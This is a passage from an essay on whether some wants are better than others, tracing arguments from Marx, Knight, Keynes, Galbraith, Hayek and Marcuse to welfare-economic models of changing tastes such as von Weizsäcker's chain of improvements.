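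Norman Geras attacked such readings in *Marx and Human Nature* (1983). According to the book's description on OverDrive, a library lending service, Geras calls the thesis ambiguous, reads it in the context of all Marx's work, and finds in the later writings an idea of human nature that Marx uses both to explain and to judge. McLellan, reviewing the book in *Marx's Concept of Human Nature*, thought Geras "succeeds completely" in showing that Marx did not reject the idea of human nature.

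The wording of the thesis leaves room for this interpretation. Someone can say that language in reality consists of the languages that particular peoples speak without denying that all peoples have a capacity for speech. Wilde reads the thesis roughly this way, as saying that the human essence shows itself in actual social relations. *The German Ideology*, which Marx was working on in the same year, is evidence for both sides. In it, he writes that the nature of individuals depends on the material conditions of their production, but he also begins his account of history with their physical organisation, which he does not treat as a product of any economy.

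Marx is much clearer about human nature in a footnote to *Capital* (1867), which *Essence and Alienation* (Byron, 2016) quotes in part. Attacking Bentham's principle of utility, he observes that to know what is useful for a dog, one must study dog-nature. Likewise, anyone who judges human actions by their utility must first study human nature in general, and then human nature as each historical epoch has modified it. Marx could hardly have written this if he thought there was no human nature in general. The footnote also identifies a gap in Bentham's method, since Bentham measures how much pleasure people get from push-pin without asking what kind of creature they are or how their society has changed them.

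Byron also argues from alienation, Marx's term for the condition of workers who have lost control of their work, its products and their own human powers. If people were only products of their society, Byron says, they would have nothing to be alienated from. Someone who thinks human nature changes with each society could reply that workers can be alienated from powers their own society has developed, even if no earlier society had known them. A weaver in 1844, for example, could see that industry had given human beings enormous creative powers and that his own job used almost none of them.

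The textual evidence for Geras's reading is strong, but a critic of wants also needs to know what this common nature contains. Byron restricts it to what is unique to human beings, which excludes hunger and thirst. The comparison with the dog suggests something broader, because thirst clearly affects what is useful for a dog, even though other animals also get thirsty.

Marx's fullest account of what is distinctively human is his early idea of species-being. As Chitty explains it, human beings differ from other animals because they produce for one another, direct their activity consciously, and treat things as examples of general kinds, as when a person uses the same log as firewood or as a stool. Marx makes a related point in *Capital* when he says that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds in imagination before building in reality. A system that reduces people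 to repeating one movement all day frustrates these capacities.

But species-being does not by itself rank one want above another. In his notes on the economist James Mill, also from 1844, Marx says that the need for a thing is irrefutable proof that the thing belongs to one's essence. This would apply to a need for gin as much as to a need for music. A distiller, like a musician, also produces for others, plans his work and acts on general concepts.

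### Many-sided development as a standard

Marx seems to rank wants against the ideal of a person whose needs and powers have developed in many directions. Chitty quotes him as saying that the rich human being is someone who needs "a totality of human life-expression". A starving man cannot appreciate food as cuisine. When people have enough to live on and can enjoy what others have made, their senses become more discriminating and their interests more varied. Marx imagines a communist society in which he could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner, without making any of these his fixed occupation.

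This ideal is not ascetic. Marx complains that economists praise workers for saving money by eating and drinking less, buying fewer books, and spending less time at the theatre, the dance hall and the pub. The ideal also does not simply favour having more wants. Capitalism multiplies wants, but Marx objects that it refines them for some people while reducing others to the barest subsistence. The ideal therefore has to apply to everyone's development.

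One life is more many-sided than another if a person exercises all the same powers in it and at least one more. A weaver's life becomes more many-sided if he keeps his job but gains the time and schooling to read and sing. This standard can rank wants by the lives they lead to. If a taste for gin leaves him too poor and too tired to do anything else, while a taste for company leads him to read, argue and organise, then the taste for company is the better want. An observer can sometimes check this, for example by finding out whether he still sings.

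However, the method often gives no answer. A violinist who practises for eight hours a day and a farmer who keeps bees and plays football exercise different powers, so neither set contains the other. Counting the powers does not help, because the count depends on how finely one divides them. The ability to tell forty gins apart could count as one power or forty. If we favour variety regardless of depth, the violinist should probably practise less, but it is unclear whether that would be an improvement.

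A more serious difficulty is that some powers are not worth developing. The seller in Marx's manuscripts who learns to exploit every weakness in his customers has acquired a real skill that takes intelligence and imagination. If *P* includes this skill, Marx's standard counts in favour of the want to swindle people. Excluding it requires a prior judgment about which powers are worth having. Marx might exclude it because it stunts the customers, whose development also matters, but that reason would not rule out spending one's life perfecting a harmless and pointless skill, such as counting blades of grass.

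The standard also assumes that developing human powers is good. Byron makes this assumption explicit when he says that *if* the flourishing of human nature is good, any society that perverts it needs to change. Wilde connects Marx's ideal to German humanism and its admiration for ancient Greece, so a sceptic may suspect that Marx mistook the tastes of a classically educated German for the needs of humanity. As with the campaigner against gin, such an origin would not refute the ideal, but Marx owes the sceptic an argument. He never set one out, and he had a reason not to, since he and Engels claimed in *The German Ideology* to have done away with moral theories.

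A communist society would face the same difficulty in practice. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx hopes that "associated producers" will bring their dealings with nature under common control. Suppose they have the labour and materials for either a concert hall or a football ground. If production creates needs, what they build will affect whether their children grow up wanting music or football. Each option would develop some powers and neglect others, and the adults would have to choose using tastes they had acquired from what earlier generations built.

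## The dispute over manufactured wants, 1922 to 1964

In the early twentieth century, most economists took people's wants as given and asked only how efficiently an economy satisfied them. This let them avoid ranking a taste for concerts against a taste for football, but it works only if wants stay the same while economists measure how far production meets them. Frank Knight, an American economist who defended economic liberty but distrusted many of the usual arguments for it, denied that wants stay the same.

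### Knight on wanting better wants

Knight (1922) argues in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* that a science needs a subject matter that will "stay put", and that wants change by their nature. He cites the economist J. M. Clark, who had observed that within a single business "one department furnishes the desires which the other departments are to satisfy". A soap company, for example, may have a factory that makes soap and an advertising office that makes people want it. An economist who takes the demand for soap as given overlooks the advertising office's part in creating it.

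Other critics, notably Thorstein Veblen, who wrote about spending for show, regretted that business multiplied wants. Knight says they would be right if satisfaction were the only good, because the best wants would then be the smallest and easiest to satisfy. But he thinks ordinary people chiefly want "more, and better wants". Suppose a clerk buys a season ticket for concerts he expects to find dull, because he would like to become someone who enjoys them. He is paying to acquire a want he doesn't yet have, though an economist may record that he wanted to hear the concerts.

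Knight compares most human aims to those of a chess player, who acts as if nothing mattered more than capturing the other side's pieces but knows that this is only the aim of the game. He also points out that people will starve or freeze before they adopt another group's diet or dress, and that much of what the well-off buy makes them less comfortable. Someone with nothing to worry about, he says, soon falls in love or goes off to hunt lions. These are one man's observations, and they fit some people better than others. Many tired parents, for example, would happily settle for comfort.

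Knight has an answer to an economist who says the clerk's wish for a better want is just another want. The clerk can't say which music he will come to love, or what he will want once he loves it. His wish is real, but it doesn't specify a result that an economist could check to see whether he got what he wanted.

If people try to improve their wants, they must think that some wants are better than others. Knight agrees, but denies that anyone can turn the ranking into a science. Any standard for criticising an aim looks like one more aim, and a scientist can only report that the two conflict. So he compares criticising values to literary criticism, which has no rules beyond using good judgement, although he thinks it quite false that one opinion is as good as another. He quotes the philosopher James Tufts, who said that the only test of goodness is that good people approve it on reflection,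 and that the test of good people is that they choose the good. Mill had tried to escape this circle by defining his judges by their experience. Knight accepts the circle, so he can offer little help when two people of good judgement disagree, for example about opera.

A year later, Knight (1923) turned to the economy as a whole in *The Ethics of Competition*. He grants that competition is an efficient incentive for getting things done, but asks which things it gets done. He compares business to a game that depends on ability, effort and luck, and contrasts the spirit of rivalry with the pagan ideal of perfection and the Christian ideal of spirituality. He concludes that people must judge an economy partly by the wants it forms.

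In one hypothetical town, households get nine of every ten things they want, but most of what they want is to outdo their neighbours. In another, they get seven out of ten, and most of their wants are for music, company and interesting work. An economist who counts only satisfied wants must prefer the first town. In Knight's view, the count cannot settle which town is better, because it leaves out what the people of each town have learned to want. More than forty years later, in *Laissez Faire Pro and Con*, Knight (1967) still insisted that no one can tell by sight or touch whether an end is good.

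### Keynes on needs that production cannot meet

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes looked beyond the Depression to 2030, when he expected living standards in what he called progressive countries to be four to eight times their 1930 level. To judge whether people would then have enough, he divided their needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others.

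Only one family in a street can have the largest house, just as only one of Rousseau's villagers could be the best dancer. Keynes said relative needs may therefore be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he thought that, barring major wars or a large increase in population, people might satisfy their absolute needs within a century, in the sense that they would rather spend their remaining energy on something other than economic gain.

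This division sorts needs by whether more production can meet them, not by whether they are worth having. A morphine addict's craving is absolute by Keynes's definition, since the addict feels it whatever anyone else has. Keynes did judge some wants by their worth, however. He called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", but thought people would have to go on honouring avarice for at least another hundred years because it helped to accumulate capital.

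He also worried about what would happen when it stopped being useful. He thought people had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", and that most of the rich who had no duties or ties had failed disastrously at leisure. An economy that needs ambitious people may therefore keep producing them long after it stops needing them.

### Galbraith's argument in steps

By 1958, John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, thought Americans were rich enough to stop treating every increase in output as urgent. In *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), an excerpt from his book *The Affluent Society*, he attributes economists' sense of urgency about output partly to their assumption that wants do not become appreciably less urgent as people satisfy more of them. Economists also assume that wants originate with the consumer.

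Galbraith thought the assumption about urgency was contrary to common sense, but he admitted that he could not disprove it. Nobody can show that hunger once hurt a man more than envy of his neighbour's new car hurts him now. So he attacked the assumption about where wants come from, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Economists defend more production on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants.
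2. This defence works only if the wants do not come from the production that satisfies them.
3. As a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. It does so passively through emulation, when one person's purchases make others want the same, and actively through advertising and salesmanship.
4. In a rich society, therefore, the urgency of wants cannot show that more production is urgent, and people may be no better off at a higher level of output than at a lower one.

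Galbraith called the process in step 3 the dependence effect. Advertising and emulation work differently, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. A government could tax or restrict the advertisements a firm decides to run, but emulation happens without anyone deciding to cause it. People would still see a neighbor's new car even if their town took down every billboard.

Emulation also covers two different cases. A family may want a washing machine because the neighbours' machine saves them a day of scrubbing every week. If every family in the street then buys one, they all save a day a week. But if a family wants a newer car only to have the newest in the street, its purchase gives the neighbours a reason to buy again, and when they have all done so no one is ahead. Keynes called this second kind of want a relative need.

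Galbraith illustrates the problem with a man attacked each morning by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If he can't help having the demons, he has every reason to look for shirts and pots. But if he bred the demons himself, and feeding them makes them more demanding, he might be better off with fewer demons. The wants are strange in both cases, but satisfying them creates more wants only in the second.

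Galbraith said that one could make an admirable case for satisfying wants with "bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins". He objected only when the process of satisfying wants also created them. As David Henderson points out in a biography for Econlib, readers often mistook this for an attack on frivolous spending like Veblen's.

He drew two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one, in step 4, is that no one can *assume* that more output makes people better off, which leaves open how much contrived wants matter. But he also wrote that wants "cannot be urgent" if someone must contrive them, and that a hungry man never needs to be told that he wants food. This implies that contrived wants matter little.

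### Hayek's reply

In his 1961 article, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), Friedrich Hayek agrees that production gives rise to most wants, and thinks the only innate ones are probably those for food, shelter and sex. But he calls the stronger conclusion, that other wants are unimportant, a "complete non sequitur".

Hayek's best example is literature. He admits that his taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and even employ writers to do it. If contrived wants had no urgency, the pupils' love of poetry would be worthless.

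The example refutes the claim that a want must be original to be urgent, but it is a weaker objection to Galbraith's cautious conclusion. A teacher asked why children should read poetry can talk about the poems, or about what adults get from them. Her argument would be circular only if she said the lessons must be worthwhile because the children asked for more after ten years of them. Galbraith accused economists of defending production in roughly that way.

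Hayek also criticises Keynes's two classes of need, which Galbraith had used. He says that, on one reading of Keynes, they describe only the extremes and leave out most of the goods on which civilised life depends. Some wants are learned but not competitive. A reader of Trollope, for example, would not want the novels if no one had written them, but she need not want them in order to feel superior to anybody.

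His other main objection is that no producer can determine what people want. Hayek thinks Galbraith implies that producers can when he writes that wants are the "fruits" of production. Every producer tries, but each competes with the others and with everything else that influences a buyer. Their "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one part of the environment that shapes tastes, and buyers can still choose among the offers. Hayek concedes that if a producer could determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

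Galbraith's argument can hold even if no single producer has that power. Suppose ten car makers advertise against one another and each keeps the same share of sales as before. Together, their campaigns may still have persuaded people to spend more on cars and less time on activities that few firms advertise, such as walking in the park. Field studies can test whether campaigns have this effect.

Hayek adds that even if each buyer heard from only one producer, the much more powerful example of other people would soon offset the harm. This is a good reply to someone who blames advertising alone, but it supports Galbraith's other explanation of how wants are created, which is emulation, his term for following other people's example. Hayek thinks most emulation is people learning from one another's experience, as the family with the washing machine did, and that critics exaggerate how much of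 it is keeping up with the Joneses.

Even when people buy things out of rivalry, Hayek denies that this shows they have enough. He recalls Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. They may have been foolish, but they still needed the food. Likewise, a household that spends its last hundred dollars on a flashier car may still need a dentist, so its foolish spending doesn't prove that extra income has no important use.

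### How much of Galbraith's argument survives

Step 2 holds only in a limited form, as the circularity problem. Step 3 is plausible as a claim about influence, but Galbraith needed evidence of the size of that influence. Hayek's examples refute the further claim that contrived wants cannot be urgent.

Murray Rothbard, an American economist who shared Hayek's hostility to socialism, attacked the evidence that business creates wants. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he calls the claim a "flimsy assertion" and says that almost no one would turn down a higher income because they had no use for it. He is surely right about that, but Galbraith would expect the same thing. If rising production keeps creating wants, people will always find a use for more money, whether or not it leaves them better off.

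Galbraith's evidence was mostly about spending. In a later edition of his chapter, he puts American advertising spending in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars, though he allows that some of it did not go towards creating wants. The figure shows that firms thought advertising worth paying for, but a firm might think so even if its advertisements only won customers from a rival, without increasing total wants.

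In a 1958 review in *Partisan Review*, the British Labour politician C. A. R. Crosland thought that Galbraith could do without the argument from origins. He proposed a simpler claim, that extra production in affluent America was much less urgent than it had been a century earlier, whether the wants it met were spontaneous or created. He thought most people would agree. Crosland disagreed with some steps in Galbraith's argument but still called himself "wholeheartedly a Galbraith disciple".

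Hayek's objection about literature doesn't apply to Crosland's version, which doesn't depend on where a want came from. But it does depend on comparing the urgency of wants in different periods, and Galbraith had said nobody could prove such comparisons. It also depends on who receives the goods. Crosland observed that if Americans sent their extra output abroad, it would consist of wheat for India and machinery for Ghana instead of longer tail fins, and the case for maximum production would be as strong as ever.

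Galbraith made bolder claims about producers in *The New Industrial State* (1967). *The Economics of John Kenneth Galbraith* explains that he rejected the "accepted sequence", in which consumers decide what they want and firms supply it, and proposed a "revised sequence", in which large firms manage demand for their own products. The Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband described the consumers in this account as "the manipulated prisoners of induced demand". In The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic We Live In*, Galbraith's son James, an economist, defends the book as a complete substitute for neoclassical thought.

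Hayek's objection applies much more strongly to the revised sequence than to the dependence effect. Galbraith wrote that because General Motors made about half of all American cars, its designs were themselves the fashion. Henderson replies that the company's share had fallen to less than half that level by 2005. A firm that can lose so many buyers does not control their choices. Car advertising may still have made them want cars more than they otherwise would have, but that is the weaker claim Galbraith made in 1958.

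In his introduction to the fortieth-anniversary edition of *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith recalled that textbooks had cited the Edsel against him, a radically designed Ford that the public refused to buy. He judged that by 1998 economists had accepted that consumers are less than sovereign, and the Edsel seemed to have disappeared from the textbooks. The car's failure did show that a large advertiser cannot sell whatever it likes, but this is compatible with advertisers having a good deal of influence. According to teaching notes on *Advertising and Behavior Control*, the philosopher Robert Arrington takes a middle position, holding that advertisements can undermine people's autonomy and sometimes do, but mostly don't.

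Another defence of Galbraith uses the dependence effect to support redistribution. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued that moving income from rich to poor raises total welfare, because an extra pound matters more to a poor person. Critics answered that no one can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. But suppose an advertising campaign makes a rich man want a second yacht, and he buys it. If the yacht only removes the lack that the campaign created, he is no better off than if he had neither the want nor the yacht. If the campaign had never run and the money had gone to a hungry family, the family would have gained and he would have lost nothing, so the case for redistribution here does not require comparing his satisfaction with theirs.

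The argument is ingenious but needs more than a tax. If the government takes the money after the campaign has run, the man still wants the yacht and is worse off than before. The argument also assumes that he gets nothing from sailing except relief from wanting to sail.

Galbraith mainly wanted to move resources to public services. He complained that Americans had clean houses but filthy streets, and expensive television but poor schools. The dependence effect, his claim that production creates the wants it satisfies, cannot justify that priority, because schools and libraries create wants too. To rank a library above a yacht, he needed to explain what makes reading worth wanting.

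### Marcuse on false needs

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher influenced by Marx, did offer a standard. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he calls a need false if it is "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression". He says such needs perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He counts as false most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying them may be very pleasant, but he calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because it stops people from noticing what is wrong with their society and how they might change it.

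Marcuse's definition of a false need combines a want's origin with its effects. A love of Trollope does not become false merely because a school taught it, so Hayek's examples have less force against Marcuse than against Galbraith. A shop assistant might work one day a week to pay for a car that she needs mainly to get to work. If car makers promoted that need and it keeps her working longer than she otherwise would, it looks false by Marcuse's definition. But she also drives to the sea on Sundays, and Marcuse himself asks whether anyone can separate the car as a nuisance from the car as a convenience.

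Marcuse says that only vital needs have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. These are food, clothing and housing "at the attainable level of culture", so what counts as adequate housing rises as a society grows richer. He ranks other needs by how far they contribute to the best possible development of all individuals, given the available resources. Like Marx's ideal of many-sided development, this standard makes it hard to say which capacities are worth developing. Reducing toil and poverty is the clearer part of the standard, and few people would object to it.

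Marcuse says that individuals themselves must decide which needs are false, but "only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer is not really theirs. He also says that no tribunal can justly claim the right to decide for them.

This leaves a gap between the present and the time when people are free. People must recognise their servitude before they can free themselves, and Marcuse thinks their false needs prevent them from recognising it. He asks how thoroughly dominated people could create the conditions of freedom by themselves, but he does not solve the problem. He also concedes that liberation always replaces one system of conditioning with another. He therefore faces Marx's difficulty again, and needs a reason to trust the answers people give after liberation more than the ones they give now.

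Critics accuse Marcuse of paternalism because he rejects a tribunal to judge people's needs, yet condemns most popular amusements himself. Part of this charge is unfair, since telling people that they are wasting their evenings does not force them to do anything. But Marcuse also says that if production served vital needs, its control "might well be centralized", and that such control would make individual autonomy possible. The controllers would have to decide what to produce before people were free enough to say what they truly needed, so for that period, at least, they would be acting as the tribunal he rejects.

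The theory is also hard to test, because nothing people say about their own wants would count against it. Suppose a factory worker says he enjoys the same television programme as his boss. Marcuse takes such shared tastes as a sign of how deeply needs that preserve the existing order have spread. A simpler explanation is that both men like the programme. If the worker insists that the taste is his own, Marcuse can reply that when people reproduce needs imposed on them, this "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls". If the worker says instead that the programme bores him and he watches because he is exhausted, that supports Marcuse too.

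Marcuse considers the objection that he exaggerates the power of the media. He replies that conditioning began long before radio and television, so people were already prepared for what they would see and hear. This may be true, but it makes his claim even harder to test, because it leaves no unconditioned group to compare with everyone else.

Researchers could still test some of Marcuse's claims. To test his claim that false needs perpetuate toil, they could find out whether people who acquire a taste for expensive goods go on to work longer hours. They could also cut a worker's hours and see how he spends his evenings. Marcuse would have some support if the worker gave up television for a choir or a union meeting. But if the worker kept watching, Marcuse could say that the man was still not free, unless he had stated beforehand how much freedom would be enough.

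## How economists judge welfare when tastes change

Economists usually count people as better off when they get more of what they prefer. This standard is hard to apply if wants keep changing, as Knight complained, or if production creates them, as Galbraith argued. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's. He thinks economists kept assuming that preferences are fixed because they saw no other way to judge an economy by what individuals want.

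### What "more satisfied" can mean

Economists can write a person's utility as u(c; s), where c is what she consumes now and s is the taste her past consumption has given her. For any given s, the function ranks everything she might consume, but the ranking may change when s changes.

At the start of the season, the clerk with the season ticket for concerts scores an evening at home 5 and a concert 4. By the end he has acquired the taste he hoped for, and scores an evening at home 3 and a concert 6. Moving from home to the concert hall has therefore taken him from 5 to 4 by his old taste, but from 3 to 6 by his new one. An economist might prefer to compare his evenings at home, scored by the old taste, with his concerts, scored by the new one, which gives a rise from 5 to 6.

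Utility numbers of this kind can't support this last comparison, though it seems the most natural, because they only show an order of preference. The economist could halve every score in the new taste, giving 1.5 for home and 3 for a concert, without changing any of the clerk's choices. The clerk would then have gone from 5 to 3 instead of from 5 to 6.

The same difficulty arises when an economist tracks progress over time. The rate at which utility changes has two parts:

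du/dt = (∂u/∂c)(dc/dt) + (∂u/∂s)(ds/dt)

The first part is the effect of consuming something different, judged by the person's taste at that moment. It is positive when her real income, the amount her money will buy, is rising. The second part is the effect of the change in taste itself. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) gives the first part an economic meaning but calls the sum of the two parts meaningless, because it compares utilities under different tastes.

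### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed to avoid the difficulty by denying that tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, like the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too". They argue that people combine market goods with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as health, prestige or the appreciation of music.

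A listener's appreciation of music depends on how long she listens and on her musical skill, which grows with education and past listening. Suppose an hour of listening costs her £10 in lost wages. As a novice she gets 2 units of appreciation from it, at £5 each, and as an experienced listener she gets 5, at £2 each. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, although her taste for it has not changed.

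Heroin works the other way. A user wants euphoria, but past use reduces the euphoria he gets from a given dose, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and costs him more. If he cuts back only slightly on euphoria in response, he will take more and more heroin and feel less and less euphoric. Stigler and Becker call this a harmful addiction and the love of music a beneficial one. They add that "harmful" does not mean unwise, since a user who correctly foresaw all the effects would be worse off if someone prevented him from using the drug. Their theory predicts that a price rise will reduce consumption much more for beneficial addictions than for harmful ones.

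With fixed tastes, "more satisfied" has a single meaning again, but this is because the theory assumes that a unit of appreciation is worth the same to the novice and the expert. An economist can redescribe any changing taste as a fixed one by naming an unobserved good, defining its quantity as u(c; s), and saying that the person wanted that good all along. Her choices would be the same under either description. A critic in Mises Daily objected that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence".

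Stigler and Becker admit that no one can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how well it explains behaviour. This is a fair test of a theory of demand, but correctly predicting what people buy would not show that they are better off.

Stigler and Becker also reply to Galbraith that an advertisement doesn't create a desire but makes a buyer believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give her more of something she already wants. If a perfume advertisement convinces her that each bottle brings twice as much prestige, the price of prestige has halved for her, and she buys more perfume. Some advertisements may well work this way, but a judgement about her welfare depends on whether the belief is true. Stigler and Becker also grant that one person's gain in distinction generally means another's loss. So even if the belief is true, Galbraith could accept their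 assumption that tastes are fixed and still doubt that making more perfume leaves people better off overall.

In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) divides the effects of the past into personal capital, which comes from a person's own experience, and social capital, which comes from other people's influence. Von Weizsäcker objects that theories of this kind bring back fixed preferences at a higher level, as preferences about which preferences to have.

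### Gintis and Pollak on tastes that really change

Other economists accepted that tastes change and asked how this affects judgements of welfare. Milton Friedman had left to psychologists the question of how wants form. Albert and Hahnel reply in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that economists can hardly compare welfare under different economic systems unless they also study how wants form.

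In *A Radical Analysis of Welfare Economics and Individual Development* (1972), Gintis extended the question from shopping to work, technology and education. His collaborator Samuel Bowles, in the memoir *Herbert Gintis and the Societal Origins of Preferences* (2024), describes the article as a Marx-inspired account of how societies produce preferences. On such an account, people's tastes depend on their jobs and schools as well as on what they have bought. Suppose a factory installs machines that make its products cheaper and the work duller, and after ten years its workers want only undemanding entertainment. An economist who judges the change by their present tastes will count it as a gain, because they can easily afford what they now want.

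Stigler and Becker could count the workers' reduced skill at enjoying harder things as a loss, but they would describe it as a rise in the price of those enjoyments. Someone who values individual development for its own sake would count it as a loss even if cheap entertainment fully made up for it.

Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, took up demand and welfare together. A model of changing tastes can predict demand without settling how to judge welfare. If attending concerts makes people buy more tickets later, an economist can estimate the effect and predict next year's sales, but she still has to choose whether to judge a concertgoer's welfare by his earlier or later tastes.

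### Von Weizsäcker's chain of improvements

Von Weizsäcker tries to avoid that choice by using only comparisons that people make with the taste they have at the time. On his test, state B is better than state A if a series of steps leads from A to B, with the person preferring each new state by the taste she formed in the previous one, and no such series leads from B back to A.

The test depends on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, the assumption that people would rather follow a chain of improvements than stay where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way. In the 2013 version, he adds the condition that they do not expect such chains to bring them back to where they began.

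People with certain tastes could welcome every change and still end up where they started. A man who prefers the sea whenever he lives in the mountains, and the mountains whenever he lives by the sea, would welcome each move back and forth. Von Weizsäcker excludes such tastes by requiring that if someone prefers y to x while she is used to x, she must still prefer y once she is used to y. For instance, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after getting used to living there. The condition allows someone to prefer Berlin while living in Berlin and Paris while living in Paris.

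He calls such tastes adaptive and describes them as a kind of "preference conservatism". The philosopher Jon Elster associates the term "adaptive" with people who stop wanting what they cannot get, but its meaning here is broader and even covers people whose tastes never change.

According to the summary of von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), chains of improvement never go in circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. But the 2013 paper shows that the condition on pairs of states is not enough by itself. It gives an example with three states:

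- Someone used to A ranks B first, A second and C third.
- Someone used to B ranks C first, B second and A third.
- Someone used to C ranks A first, C second and B third.

Each ranking is consistent and nobody regrets a move, so the tastes are adaptive. Yet a person with these tastes would willingly move from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A.

Von Weizsäcker rules out such circles for two goods by adding three assumptions. Preferences must be continuous, so that a very small change in goods or tastes does not reverse a clear preference. People must prefer more of everything to less. The third assumption concerns indifference curves, which join combinations of goods a person likes equally. If curves from two different tastes pass through the same point, they must either coincide or meet only there. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if someone can improve her situation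 in two steps, she can reach the same end by way of some mixture of the start and the end. These assumptions are sufficient, though perhaps not all necessary, in his simplest model, where tastes catch up with consumption after one period.

He proves that a single function V ranks all the states if there are no circles and a person's long-run purchases at given prices do not depend on her initial taste. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when a chain of improvements leads from x to y. V gives economists a fixed measure again, even though the person's tastes keep changing.

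He cites research on habit formation as evidence that real tastes are adaptive. This research finds that past consumption of a good raises present demand for it, which supports the condition on pairs but provides little evidence about the other assumptions. He also calls the success of Western society over several centuries "proof" of his hypothesis (the quotation marks are his). That argument is weak because calling those centuries a success already assumes that the changes were improvements.

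### A worked example

Suppose a woman spends her evenings in one of three ways. At F she sees friends every evening, at M she mixes friends with an online role-playing game, and at R she plays the game every evening. She scores them as follows:

| Taste formed at | F | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| M | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| R | 6 | 8 | 10 |

While she is used to F, she scores F at 8, M at 9 and R at 4, so she would refuse to go straight to R but would try M. Once she is used to M, she scores R at 10, M at 9 and F at 7, so she moves on to R rather than back to F. Once she is used to R, she scores both M and F below it and stays. She would therefore go from F to R in steps she prefers at the time, but would not go back, so R is better than F on von Weizsäcker's test.

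He shows that circles cannot arise if each state scores at least as high by the taste formed there as by any other taste. These scores meet that condition. F gets its highest score, 8, from the taste formed at F. M's highest score is 9 and R's is 10, and the tastes formed at M and R give them those scores, although in each case the previous taste gives the same one. Along the chain, the scores run 8, 9, 9, 10, 10. Every step raises the score and getting used to a new state never lowers it, so she cannot return to where she began. The numbers are only a device for proving this. Halving all the scores in one row would not change her choices or the verdict.

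The result depends on timing. If someone offers her R the day after she first tries M, she may still have the taste she formed at F and refuse it. Whoever wants to move her to R has to wait until she is used to M.

The verdict also doesn't depend on what the letters stand for. If F is films, M is murder mysteries and R is Russian novels, the table could describe a film lover who would at first have found Russian novels unbearable but came to love them through murder mysteries. Many people would welcome this change and worry about the other, but the test cannot distinguish them.

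### Who supplies the steps

Without M, no chain would lead between F and R in either direction, so the test could not rank them. A games company that introduces an occasional version of its game therefore makes R count as better than F, as well as making R easier to reach.

With different tastes, a supplier could even reverse the ranking. Suppose there is also G, a café where friends play games together. The woman scores G 5 when she is used to F and 11 when she is used to R. Once she is used to G, she scores F 9, G 8 and R 7. Assume she would never move directly between M and G. If M exists but G does not, R is better than F. If G exists but M does not, she can go from R to G to F but not back, so F is better than R. If both exist, she can go round in a circle and the test gives no answer. Each pair of states still satisfies the condition about Berlin and Paris.

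Von Weizsäcker's further assumptions rule out this reversal. But his proof depends on continuity, and he says he could not simply extend the theorem to goods that come only in whole numbers. His proof therefore doesn't cover some of the choices that change people most, such as having a child or taking a job in another city.

Even where von Weizsäcker's assumptions hold, a person may want to refuse the first step because she foresees where it will lead. The woman at F gives R a score of only 4, so if she expects M to lead to R, she has a good reason to stay away from the game. Stigler and Becker say that some people never try heroin because they anticipate what it will do to them. The Improvement Axiom implies that such people would rather follow the chain. Von Weizsäcker calls the axiom highly plausible. It may be when people cannot predict their future tastes, but their ignorance is a poor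 reason to trust the result. His test also ranks addiction above never having started if the first dose of an addictive drug is free and pleasant and withdrawal is painful.

Von Weizsäcker welcomes "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards. He thinks a majority would usually vote to keep things as they are, so markets can escape stagnation when politics would not. However, the woman would be equally glad afterwards whether she moved straight from F to R or from R to F, so her later approval can't show which move is the improvement.

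In *Endogenous preferences*, Dold (2023) discusses von Weizsäcker's proposal and argues that economists should care about two kinds of freedom. Outcome freedom lets people satisfy their preferences as they change, and process freedom lets them reflect critically on their preferences and surroundings. The woman has outcome freedom at every step, since nobody forces her to play. She has process freedom only if she can consider how the game is changing her, which requires information and certain personal capacities. Dold's distinction lets us object to how the company led her to R without claiming that R is worse. But if she reflects carefully and still disagrees with her former self, her process freedom doesn't determine which of them is right.

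In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2025) apply a similar idea to nudges, which are small changes to how people present a choice, made to influence what others choose. Defenders of nudging usually say that it helps people get what they themselves want, but that standard gives no guidance if the nudge changes what they want. Fabian and Dold defend nudging only under certain conditions.

### Choice and felt happiness

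The economist Tyler Cowen points out that even when tastes are settled, what people want may not be what makes them happy. In *Does the conflict between cardinal utility and ordinal preferences just keep on getting worse?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he says that addiction explains only some of this mismatch. People may want to help the world without expecting to be happier for it, or deeply want a family while doubting that children will make them happier.

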